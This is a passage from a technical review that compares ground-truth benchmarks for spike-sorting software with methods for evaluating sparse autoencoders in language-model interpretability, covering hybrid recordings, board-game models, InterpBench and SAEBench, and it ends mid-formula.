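The known neurons in the two kinds of data may also differ in ways unrelated to realism. A hundred stray spikes lower precision to 0.75 for a unit with 300 correct spikes, but only to 0.97 for a unit with 3,000. If the paired neurons fired less often than the simulated ones, their precision would be lower even with the same number of stray spikes. All of SpikeForest's data is public, so anyone could check this by comparing neurons with similar firing rates and spike sizes.

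The comparison between KiloSort and its successor KiloSort2 also depended on the kind of data. KiloSort2 had the higher average accuracy, especially on paired recordings. On simulated recordings, particularly those from tetrodes (bundles of four electrodes), KiloSort found more neurons with an accuracy above 0.8. This reversal is weaker evidence than the one for precision and recall, because one result is an average and the other is a count. When a program crashed, SpikeForest estimated the missing values for the average but added nothing to the count. Both versions crashed more often than any other program, so the count may partly reflect which version crashed on which recordings.

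SAE researchers cannot compare errors on planted and real data in this way, because a language model's true features are unknown.

### What paired recordings miss

When only one neuron per recording is known, false units do not lower a program's score. A program that returns 500 units scores 1.0 if one of them matches the known neuron perfectly, even if the other 499 are false. Experimenters cannot tell whether those units are false, because nobody knows how many other neurons the probe picked up. On the simulated recordings, where every neuron is known, KiloSort2 produced the most false units of any program, but SpikeForest's scores did not yet count them. The scoring also uses the true firing times to choose the best unit. If a program returned a strict and a loose version of the same neuron, it would be scored on the better one, though an experimenter without those times might pick the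 worse.

Small samples are another problem. One group of paired recordings in SpikeForest had 15 known neurons, and only 11 of them had spikes large enough for any program to sort. If a program splits one of those 11 neurons in half, its accuracy for that neuron falls from about 1 to 0.5, and its average accuracy across the 11 falls by about 0.05. Magland and colleagues warn that a single such error can decide which program ranks first on that group of recordings.

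Most of the paired recordings lasted between 5 and 20 minutes, so a neuron that fires once a second may supply only a few hundred spikes. The probe also has little time to drift. Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*, argue that this makes paired recordings much easier to sort than long recordings from awake animals. SpikeForest includes 29 paired recordings from awake, moving mice, made with a probe that had the second electrode glued onto it, so the paper's claim that all existing paired recordings came from anaesthetised animals is not quite right.

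The neurons are not a random sample either. Neto and colleagues attached the pipette only when they saw spikes, so a neuron that stayed silent as the pipette approached could not be selected. The pipette must also stay attached long enough to collect useful data, which probably favours some cells over others.

From newer recordings in awake mice, Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth* that these limits have probably led conventional benchmarks to overestimate how well sorting programs perform in the awake brain. The errors were systematic, and programs most often missed spikes when a neuron fired in a burst and its spikes overlapped with those of other neurons. Most of the missed spikes seemed to have been assigned to other units, which contained so many wrong spikes that merging them back would not cleanly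 fix the error. Roughly half of the false spikes probably came from overlaps that the program had resolved wrongly. An average accuracy would hide these errors, as it would for the near-simultaneous spikes that Garcia and colleagues simulated.

### Overfitting to a public benchmark

The developers of at least four of the ten programs used SpikeForest to improve their software. Benchmarks are partly meant for this, but a program could become better at SpikeForest without becoming better at sorting new recordings. Some competitions prevent this by keeping the true answers private. Magland and colleagues instead published everything so that others could inspect and reproduce the results.

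They expect any bias from overfitting to be small. They argue that even a program with dozens of adjustable settings would be hard to overfit to 650 different recordings, especially since each program used the same settings throughout. The code is also public, so other researchers could spot any attempt to exploit the benchmark.

The 650 recordings are less varied than they might appear, because those in the same group share a laboratory or a simulator, and many differ only in settings such as the noise level or the number of neurons. For judging overfitting, the 13 groups are probably a better guide than the 650 recordings. Developers can also adapt an algorithm's design to a benchmark, which would be harder to spot in the code than a suspicious setting. A possible example is MountainSort4, which came first in SpikeForest's results on a set of recordings sorted by human experts. Magland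 and colleagues say this is unsurprising because MountainSort4's developers had used that data source while building it.

The same concern applies to the SAE improvements that Claude found by optimising on SynthSAEBench. In both fields, the best test is data the developers have not seen. The new recordings from awake mice could provide this test for spike sorting, but a lower score on them would not prove overfitting, because they may be harder to sort. To show overfitting, a program tuned on SpikeForest would have to lose more accuracy than programs that were not tuned on it.

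### How a hybrid recording is built

To make a hybrid recording, an experimenter takes the average spike shape of a well-isolated unit, chooses a set of firing times, and adds the shape to a real recording at each of those times:

$$V'_c(t) = V_c(t) + \sum_k T_c(t - t_k).$$

Here $V_c$ is the real voltage on channel $c$, $T_c$ is the added spike's shape on that channel, and $t_k$ is the time of the $k$-th added spike. In MEArec's simulations, the experimenter has to model everything in the recording. In a hybrid recording, the noise, the other neurons' spikes and probe movement come from the real $V_c$, and only the added spikes are artificial.

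The experimenter can build a large sample by adding many known neurons to the same recording and repeating the process with others. But adding too many would change the recording's character. If the probe drifts, the added spikes have to drift with it, or they would stand out from the real ones. Most of the neurons in the recording remain unknown, so programs aren't penalized for reporting false units here either. Pachitariu and colleagues therefore counted false units only in their full simulations, where most programs, including Kilosort4, returned 50 to 100.

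SAE researchers cannot easily copy this method. They could add a known direction to a language model's activations, but the model would not have learned to use it, so some build small transformers around known variables instead.

### Kilosort4's hybrid test

Pachitariu and colleagues started from three recordings with little drift, made in different laboratories and brain areas. They ran Kilosort4 on each recording, chose 100 of the best-isolated units at random, and averaged each unit's spikes. They added these average shapes to the same recording, eight electrode sites (80 micrometres) above or below the original position. The added neurons fired about twice a second, at a rate that rose and fell with the activity around them. Kilosort4 did best of the ten programs tested on the 300 added neurons. Every other version of Kilosort except the first also outperformed all the programs from other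 developers.

The test is partly circular, because Kilosort4 supplied the spike shapes that it later had to find. The test excludes neurons that Kilosort4 cannot isolate, so it would not reward a spike sorter that is better at finding them. Pachitariu and colleagues acknowledge that hybrid datasets "depend on finding the neurons in the first place".

The added spikes could also have helped Kilosort4 because every spike of an added neuron had exactly the same shape and size. When Kilosort4 searches for one of its learned templates, it treats each spike as having the template's average size, which was true of the added spikes. Real spikes vary, so this simplification should reduce Kilosort4's accuracy on real neurons, though it did not here.

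Some of the shapes may not belong to single neurons. Pachitariu and colleagues selected well-isolated units by how rarely a unit's spikes came too close together. In one simulated study, Magland and colleagues had found that a similar measure predicted true accuracy for IronClust's units but not for those of KiloSort or KiloSort2. If a selected unit mixed two neurons, its average shape would be a blend of both. The firing times would still be known exactly, but the test would no longer show whether a program can find a real neuron.

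However, a sorter that has found a shape once may not find it again at a new position, among different neighbours. Kilosort4 also ranked first in the simulations with drift, which used shapes from units that pyKilosort had found. This is a useful check because pyKilosort, a Python version of Kilosort2.5, uses a different clustering method from Kilosort4. But the check cannot rule out an advantage for the whole Kilosort family.

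Paired recordings do not show whether the hybrid test by Pachitariu and colleagues favoured Kilosort. Kilosort2 beat IronClust and SpyKING CIRCUS in that test but, as they note, performed about as well as both on SpikeForest's paired recordings. They attribute the similar scores to the paired recordings being easy, with little drift and few faint neurons. Drift cannot explain the difference between the two tests, since the hybrid recordings also had little of it. Faint neurons might, because SpikeForest's averages leave them out, but so might a bias towards Kilosort in the hybrid test.

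A direct test would be to build hybrid recordings from the units of several programs and run every program on all of them. If Kilosort4's lead shrank on shapes that IronClust or MountainSort4 had found, the source of the shapes would partly explain the lead. Xiao and Wilson's experiment with SAEs had this crossed design. Paired recordings offer an even cleaner source of shapes because they don't require a sorting program. Neto and colleagues obtained each neuron's shape by averaging the probe's signal around each spike that the pipette recorded. Only a few dozen such shapes exist, but an experimenter could add each to many recordings.

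### The 2026 evaluation pipeline

In *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) built a much larger hybrid test on the SpikeInterface package. They chose hybrid data because real ground truth covers at most a few dozen neurons, while simulations often miss the complexity of real recordings. The journal *eLife* raised the same objection to *Opening the black box*, which proposes a new sorting framework. It judged the paper's evidence incomplete, partly because the simulation might not reflect real data.

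The pipeline adds only ten neurons to a recording at a time, to avoid changing it too much, and repeats this five times with different neurons. This gave 1,800 known neurons across 36 recordings from Neuropixels 1.0 probes, and 3,000 across 60 recordings from single shanks of Neuropixels 2.0 probes. The pipeline also estimates how the probe drifted and moves the added spikes to match, so the test does not need unusually stable recordings. Each comparison required hundreds of separate jobs, which took less than a day in parallel, compared with an estimated five weeks or more on one computer.

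Kilosort4 was more accurate than Kilosort2.5, by 0.28 standard deviations on Neuropixels 1.0 probes and 0.41 on Neuropixels 2.0 probes. The difference was largest for neurons with faint spikes. Kilosort4 matched 3,652 of the 4,800 added neurons (76%) with an accuracy of at least 0.2, while Kilosort2.5 matched 3,046 (63%). For neurons that both programs found, Kilosort4 usually recovered more of the spikes but included slightly more wrong ones. Kilosort4 took almost twice as long to run.

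These results are good evidence that circularity does not explain Kilosort4's lead over Kilosort2.5. The shapes for the Neuropixels 1.0 recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a research consortium that, according to Pachitariu and colleagues, processed its recordings with pyKilosort. If a program has an advantage on shapes from its own units, Kilosort2.5 should have had it here, yet Kilosort4 still did better. The people who ran the test also had no part in writing the Kilosort4 paper. But they compared only two versions of Kilosort, so the results do not show whether the earlier hybrid test was fair to IronClust or MountainSort4.

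Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues also tested whether laboratories could save storage by compressing recordings to about a seventh of their size, which discards some of the signal. Across both probe types, the number of neurons that Kilosort4 matched fell from 3,612 to 3,405. The uncompressed figure differs from the 3,652 in the first comparison because the researchers drew a new random set of added neurons. That difference of 40, less than 1% of the 4,800 neurons, gives a rough idea of the test's random variation. The loss of 207 from compression is clearly larger, though still small. Researchers could not have detected either difference with a set of 11 paired neurons.

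The added neurons are still simpler than real ones. They fired at random, about 15 times a second on average, whereas the example neuron that Neto and colleagues recorded fired roughly once a second. The test therefore reveals little about neurons that rarely fire, which the experts in Pedreira and colleagues' study were most likely to miss. Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the firing patterns may not match those of the surrounding neurons, and that they did not match the spike shapes to the brain region. The added spikes also did not shrink or widen during a burst, as real ones do. A program could therefore do very well on this hybrid test and still miss many spikes in bursts that overlap with other neurons' spikes, where Saccomano and colleagues found that programs miss the most.

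## Systems whose inner variables are partly known

A hybrid recording contains a few known neurons among many unknown ones. Interpretability researchers can get something similar by studying a network that probably has to track certain variables to do its task, such as the positions of pieces on a chessboard. They can also train a network to follow steps they have chosen, or try methods on a machine that engineers designed. These systems are closer to a real model than planted vectors are, but a score against known variables means little if the system doesn't use those variables.

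### Board games

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two small language models, one trained on 20 million random games of Othello and the other on 16 million human games of chess. Each model receives only a list of moves and predicts the next one. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover almost the whole board position from either model's activations. The researchers trained over 500 SAEs for each game on the activations after the sixth of eight layers. They compared the SAE latents with simple facts about the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 such facts for chess, and two colours of disc give 128 for Othello.

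Their first measure, coverage, is high when each fact has a single latent that detects it well. For a set $\mathcal G$ of facts it is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_j F_1(z_j, g),$$

where latent $z_j$ counts as on if its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. The second measure, board reconstruction, allows several latents to share a fact. Using 1,000 games, the researchers found every latent that was right about a fact at least 95% of the times it fired. In 1,000 other games they predicted the fact whenever any of these latents fired, and then calculated the F1 score of the predicted board.

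Suppose a white knight stands on f3 in 100 positions. One latent fires on the 50 where Black also has a bishop on g4, and another fires on the other 50. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so the best F1 for this fact is 0.67, even though the two latents together predict the knight perfectly. The chess SAEs contained somewhat similar latents. Karvonen's post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes one that indicated a white knight on f3 with 98% certainty whenever it fired. When it fired at more than half its maximum strength, it also indicated a black bishop on g4 with 98% certainty.

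The best scores were:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs picked up something that the models had learned, since the same method found almost nothing in a model with random weights. The researchers also excluded pieces on their starting squares from the score. Most pieces are still on those squares early in a chess game, so the length of the move list reveals much of the board. For an SAE trained after the first layer, where the model has computed little about the position, the F1 for reconstructing the board was 0.52 with these pieces included and 0.01 without them.

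Coverage has a less obvious floor, because a latent that fires on every position has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$ for a fact that is true with probability $p$, or 0.33 when $p = 0.2$. Coverage also favours wider SAEs because it takes the best score among all their latents. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher than those with 4,096, although the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction showed no difference. They treat this as evidence for their measures, but some of the gain may come from having twice as many latents to choose from.

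The gap between coverage and reconstruction in chess has two possible explanations. The model may represent common configurations of pieces, as Karvonen suspects by analogy with chess experts, who remember realistic positions much better than random ones. Or the model may store each square separately and the SAE may have merged them, as in the earlier example of French and legal text. Either would produce the same scores. Karvonen therefore says that nobody knows what the maximum coverage should be, and that a faithful SAE might score well below 1.

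The probes also had the advantage of labels, as they did on SynthSAEBench. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) judged SAEs more favourably on an Othello model. It found that they gave more robust and better separated insights into compositional features, while linear probes mainly detected features useful for classification. The two results are compatible because a method can be worse at reading individual squares but better at showing how the model combines them.

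### Supervised dictionaries for a language task

GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how the model does it. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between words, detect the repeated name and its position. Others then suppress that name, so a final group copies the other name to the output.

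Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this account to describe every such sentence with three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which of the two comes first. They then calculated a direction for each value of each attribute. For an activation $a$, the direction for Mary as the indirect object is

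$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

Averaging over many sentences cancels the effects of the subject and the word order if these vary independently of the indirect object. The reconstruction of an activation is the overall mean plus the three directions that apply to the sentence. This supervised dictionary is a standard for judging SAEs on the same activations.

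To test approximation, the researchers replaced the activations of a group of heads with their reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. They also removed the reconstruction, leaving only the mean and the reconstruction error, to see whether the preference disappeared. The supervised dictionary passed both tests. L1 SAEs trained on sentences from this task also did well, but those trained on general web text did not.

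The test of control was harder. To change the indirect object from Mary to another name, the researchers subtracted Mary's direction from the activation and added the other name's direction. The edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same word as it did with the real activation from a sentence containing the new name. For an SAE, they allowed two changes, such as removing one latent and adding another, and chose the changes that brought the activation closest to the real one.

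An SAE could score well on this test without separating the attributes if it had one latent for every combination of the two names and their order. Swapping that latent would replace all of the sentence's information. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. L1 SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, while TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, another recent design, were competitive with it. In a second task, where GPT-2 has to name a later year than the one in the sentence, swapping two latents gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% with no edit.

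These successes came from SAEs trained on the task's own narrow set of sentences. General-purpose L1 SAEs did even worse at control than the task-specific ones. A further test used a small model and TopK SAEs, both trained on the same children's stories. Changing as many as eight latents did not match the effect of the supervised directions. People examining an unfamiliar model would use SAEs of this general kind, so the favourable results provide little evidence about that use.

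To assess interpretability, Makelov and colleagues compared each latent with the attributes and their combinations. Many latents matched one with an F1 above 0.8. But the supervised dictionary also revealed a failure that would not have been visible from the SAEs alone. One attention head uses both names, and removing either from its input changes the model's preference by about the same amount. Yet across many training settings, the SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for up to 85% of the indirect objects but no more than 10% of the subjects. The directions for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. When the researchers shortened them, the SAEs captured more of the subjects, which is strong evidence that length was part of the cause.

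The SAEs also tended to split word order, which has only two values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning. The researchers reproduced this with planted data consisting of two clusters of points, where an SAE with enough latents had a lower loss than one with just the two correct directions, even with unlimited data. They add that splitting an attribute isn't necessarily a mistake, because the attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of the model's activity.

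### When the reference variables are wrong

In Othello, labelling discs as black or white is a natural but misleading choice of variables. The latents that Karvonen and colleagues found usually track whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A perfect detector of "my disc on d3" matches "black disc on d3" only on Black's turns. Scored against "black disc on d3" over both players' turns, it would have a precision and recall of about 0.5, even if it were exactly the variable the model uses. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only positions with White to move. They knew to do so because earlier researchers had found that the models represent discs relative to the player about to move.

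Makelov and colleagues criticise the board-game test because facts that make sense to people may not be the ones a model computes with. They took their own attributes from a circuit that others had already studied, and checked that editing the attributes changed the model's output as expected. They also tried other attributes, and one set that could in principle have expressed more ended up approximating the same directions. Even so, they list the choice of attributes as a central limitation. Their causal tests show that the three attributes are good enough to control the model on these sentences, but another set might be too.

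Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) state their guess about the model's variables explicitly in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. For two-digit addition, they suppose that a language model carries the one. They test this with an interchange intervention, which copies part of one computation into another. The sum 17 + 25 requires a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If certain features hold the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

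They ran the same kind of test on school science questions, where the supposed variable is the position of the correct answer among the four choices. The scores below are averages over layers:

| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer position, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned with supervision | 76 | 74 | 31 | 54 |
| Neurons | 63 | 69 | 33 | 47 |
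| Principal components | 64 | 72 | 32 | 37 |
| SAE latents | 54 | 55 | 32 | 38 |

For the answer position, the supervised method shows that the models contain something that behaves much like the supposed variable, so the choice of variable is unlikely to explain the SAEs' lower scores. Splitting the variable into several latents would not explain them either, because the trained mask could select any number of latents. The SAEs probably lost some of the relevant information in their reconstruction error or mixed it with other information. These were public, general-purpose SAEs, and such SAEs also performed weakly in Makelov and colleagues' tests.

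The scores for the carry don't support the same conclusion. No method exceeded 65% even in its best layer, although Llama-3.1 answers 96% of the additions correctly and the test used only sums that the model got right. All the methods may have missed the carry, or the models may add in some other way. A supervised method can help check the reference variable, because when it fails too, a low score for an SAE is almost no evidence about the SAE.

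### Transformers built around a known circuit

Researchers can know a network's variables by choosing them in advance. The compiler *Tracr* turns short, readable programs into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Every step of the program then has a known place in the network. But most of the weights in these networks are zero and none of their features are in superposition, so a method that works on them may not work on a trained model.

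Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new transformers to follow known programs. They assigned each step of a program to one component of the network, such as an attention head, and trained the network on three requirements:

- The network gives the right answer.
- When the experimenter replaces an assigned component's activation with its value on another input, the network's answer changes as the program's would if the same step were replaced.
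- Replacing the activation of an unassigned component does not change the answer.

Earlier researchers had used only the first two requirements. Gupta and colleagues showed that a network can satisfy both while its unassigned components do part of the computation, in which case the supposed circuit is not the real one. When they added the third requirement, the main networks passed every swap in the validation data. The collection contains 86 networks, one of which performs a simplified version of indirect object identification.

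The researchers used two tests to check whether their networks resemble ordinary ones. The weights were distributed similarly to those of a network trained normally on the same task, while Tracr's were not. ACDC, a program that searches for circuits, also behaved more like it does on normal networks when it was run on the new networks than when it was run on Tracr's. However, when the researchers set components to zero instead of swapping in real values, some components outside the circuit affected the answer. They suspect that zeroing is unreliable, but acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely accurate. The gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, were also very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks performed perfectly.

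The benchmark's main result is that ACDC found the circuits more accurately than a method that learns by following gradients. Earlier comparisons had not found a clear difference between the two. The gradient-based method may have done worse only because the benchmark's gradients are unusually small. Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis. Like the lower-bound argument for SynthSAEBench, that description assumes that the artificial system is no harder than a real one.

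Mueller and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how well findings transfer from constructed networks to ordinary language models. On a network built in the InterpBench way, measuring the effect of each connection directly located the known circuit less well than random guessing (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). On the same task in GPT-2, this method did better than all the others. But it did poorly on Qwen-2.5, so the constructed network may differ from GPT-2 no more than another ordinary model does. They also ran this slow method on fewer examples, which could explain some of the inconsistency.

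Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because each of their networks does a single task and has too few features for superposition. Evan Anders, in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks*, tried to fix this by training several known circuits into one network and routing them all through the same layer of neurons. He hoped this would force individual neurons to take part in several circuits, making the networks a suitable test for SAEs, but he ran out of time to check whether it did.

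Existing tests of SAEs use networks whose variables are less certain. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon and Krueger (2024) trained transformers on text from artificial grammars, including one for simple English sentences. The SAEs often found interpretable latents, but the results depended heavily on the training settings, and latents that correlated with a feature of the text did not always affect the network's computation. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) used a similar English grammar and reports that all but one of the SAE designs tested had latents that fired together across different parts of speech. It's unclear whether this is an error, because the experimenters know the grammar that produced the text but not the network's variables, which may include features that nouns and verbs share.

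In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the reference concepts are words in particular roles, such as a noun naming who performs the action. The latents of TopK SAEs matched these concepts less closely than those of SAEs trained with the correct labels, which was likely given that the TopK SAEs had no labels. But both kinds of SAE reconstructed the activations of real language models well, so good reconstruction was again not evidence that the latents matched the concepts.

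*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) adds a causal test to a small planted model. When only one feature is present, the experimenter switches off the matching latent and passes the result through the model's output stage. That feature's output should fall while the others stay the same. The test can catch errors that cosine similarity misses. A latent may point in the right direction but never fire when its feature is present, or it may point in exactly the opposite direction, which the usual absolute cosine counts as a perfect match.

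### A microprocessor as a test of neuroscience

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience's standard methods to a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. The chip's "behaviours" were starting up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor switching on as a spike.

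They first removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Those that a neuroscientist might mistake for "Donkey Kong transistors" perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, which that game happened to need.

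Next they looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons tuned to a stimulus. They found some that were strongly tuned, but none of the five they show was directly involved in setting the brightness. SAE latents can mislead in the same way. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives an example in which a stronger association between a latent and a label did not mean that editing the latent had a larger effect.

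Granger causality, a method for inferring influence from timing, had mixed success. It correctly detected that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect its accumulator, which holds results. For one game, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

The method closest to an SAE was non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the activity of all the transistors as sums of a few components. Jonas and Kording compared six components from Space Invaders with 25 known signals in the chip. Some closely followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the switch between reading and writing memory. These are real variables of the machine, so they would have counted towards a score like coverage. But the components did not show how the chip decodes an instruction or adds two numbers, so a decomposition can recover real variables without explaining the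 computation.

How much of this applies to trained networks is debatable. The warnings about measuring tuning and removing single parts carry over, because neither method depends on what the parts are made of. But six components are very different from the thousands of sparse latents in an SAE, and the researchers had no numerical standard for "understanding". They also recorded only the start-up of three games, during which the chip does many things at once. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can come close to this by comparing sentences that differ in one name and swapping activations between them. Experiments of this kind produced the account of indirect object identification.

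Jonas and Kording recommend trying methods on known machines before trusting them on brains. Interpretability researchers have discussed online whether their field should adopt the same rule. One of them, who had worked on InterpBench, proposed requiring methods to give correct results on models whose workings are known, which would leave the problem of making those models realistic enough. Another agreed that this was valuable but said that every such model has one of two weaknesses. If researchers train the model in the normal way, they can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expect, such as carrying digits in addition. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training or the algorithm may be unrealistic, as the tiny gradients in InterpBench suggest. A method that failed on both kinds of model would be harder to defend, since neither weakness could explain both failures.

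## Downstream tasks for sparse autoencoders

An ordinary language model, unlike a chess model or a network built around a known program, has no known variables to score an SAE against. Researchers therefore also judge SAEs by what people can do with them, such as detecting harmful requests or changing what a model writes about. Some SAE designs do clearly better than others on these tasks, but simpler methods usually outperform all of them when people can name the concept in advance.

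### The case for tasks

A task on a real model doesn't require guessing what the model's features are like, as planted data does, because the activations already contain whatever structure the model has. The score is also meaningful to people who aren't interested in dictionaries. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues called downstream performance "a robust signal of usefulness" when they announced SAEBench.

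Reconstruction scores are easy to improve without understanding a model any better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that if SAEs advance understanding, they should improve results on some real task that is hard to fake.

In the same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a more practical reason. They doubt that a model has a single list of true features, but an imperfect decomposition could still help people notice that a model is deceiving them. They reasoned that if SAEs are ever going to help with goals that ambitious, SAEs should already make something new possible. This inference is open to doubt, since a young technique can take years to overtake established ones. But they would have been encouraged even by an SAE that came close to a good baseline while working differently.

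### How SAEBench scores an SAE

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order, and scored them on eight measures. Three of these test how well the model predicts text from the SAE's reconstruction, how much absorption occurs, and whether switching off latents can remove dangerous biological knowledge. The other five are discussed below.

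Sparse probing tests whether a single latent detects a concept that people have labelled, such as the language of a text or the profession of the person in a biography. Researchers average each latent's activation over a text and pick the latent whose average differs most between texts with and without the concept. They then train a simple classifier on that latent alone and measure its accuracy on new texts. The test covers 35 yes-or-no tasks and changes nothing inside the language model.

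Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately misled classifier. The researchers train it to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, so it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. A second classifier, trained on gender, then identifies the 20 latents that carry the most gender information. The researchers set these latents to zero and test the first classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. The score is

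$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{a^* - a_0}.$$

$a_0$ and $a_1$ are the biased classifier's accuracy before and after the change, and $a^*$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained to predict profession from unbiased data. If the three values are 60%, 81% and 95%, the SAE recovers 21 of a possible 35 points and scores 0.6.

Targeted probe perturbation works on any dataset with several classes and needs no biased training data. The researchers train one probe per class, such as dentist or architect, and find the latents most relevant to each. They then set one class's latents to zero and see which probes get worse. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy without the latents for class $i$. In terms of lost accuracy, the score is

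$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

If removing a class's latents costs its own probe 25 points on average and the other probes 2 points, the score is 0.23.

Both tests set latents to zero because this is a stricter check than increasing a few latents. Strongly increasing one latent can change a model's behavior even if the concept is spread over dozens of them. Zeroing removes the concept completely only if the researchers have found every latent that represents it.

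RAVEL tests whether an SAE separates different facts about the same thing. For example, Gemma encodes that Paris is in France and that people there speak French. A trained mask selects which latent values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". If the SAE separates country from language, some choice of latents will make Gemma output Japan as the country of Paris but still output French as its language. The score is the average of two success rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others unchanged. A supervised method that learned its own directions scored 0.87, which suggests what score is achievable.

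Automated interpretation measures how easily a latent can be interpreted, not how useful it is. GPT-4o mini reads texts on which a latent fires and describes the latent. Using only that description, a language model then predicts which of 14 other texts will activate the latent. Ten of the 14 are random, so if the latent rarely fires, always answering "none" would be correct for about 71% of the texts.

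### The Matryoshka result

At L0 values between 40 and 200, the range most researchers use, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL and the two tests that set latents to zero. They reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so a researcher who chose a design by reconstruction would have missed the one that separated concepts best. Their lead was 30–40% for absorption and spurious correlation removal, but small for sparse probing, where all designs scored within a narrow range. The lead often disappeared above an L0 of 200.

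Wider dictionaries made most designs worse at spurious correlation removal, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the decline occurred because zeroing 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. When they zeroed anywhere from 5 to 500 latents, designs without a hierarchy still tended to get worse with width. They suspect that wider SAEs split general concepts into narrower ones, which the nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE discourages.

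This is good evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are useful for finding and removing broad concepts. It is weaker evidence that they match the model's own features more closely, because the tests use broad labels (gender, profession and type of product). If Gemma represented gender through a hundred narrow features for particular names, titles and pronouns, a faithful SAE would have a hundred gender latents, and zeroing 20 of them would leave most of the signal in place. An SAE that merged the narrow features into a few general latents would score higher.

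The ranking also comes mainly from results on one language model. The Matryoshka advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's weaker representations of concepts such as professions, which is plausible but untested.

The best L0 depended on the measure. It was often low for readability, moderate for spurious correlation removal, and above 400 for RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation. If each layer has one correct L0, as *Sparse but Wrong* suggests, at least some of these measures do not track recovery.

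SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods outperform SAEs on several of its tasks.

### Probing on 113 datasets

An SAE computes its code from the activation vector, so the code cannot contain information that the vector lacks. With plenty of labelled examples, a flexible enough classifier trained on the activations should therefore do at least as well as one trained on the code. An SAE might still help when labels are scarce or unreliable, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful latents is less able to fit chance patterns in its training data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs provide this advantage.

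They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents of Gemma-2-9B's SAEs that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods trained on the raw activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

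With so many methods and datasets, some SAE probe will win somewhere by luck. The researchers therefore imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best AUC on validation data. Let $p^*(Q)$ be the method this practitioner picks from a set $Q$. If $B$ contains the ordinary methods and $S$ the SAE probes, the value of having SAEs is

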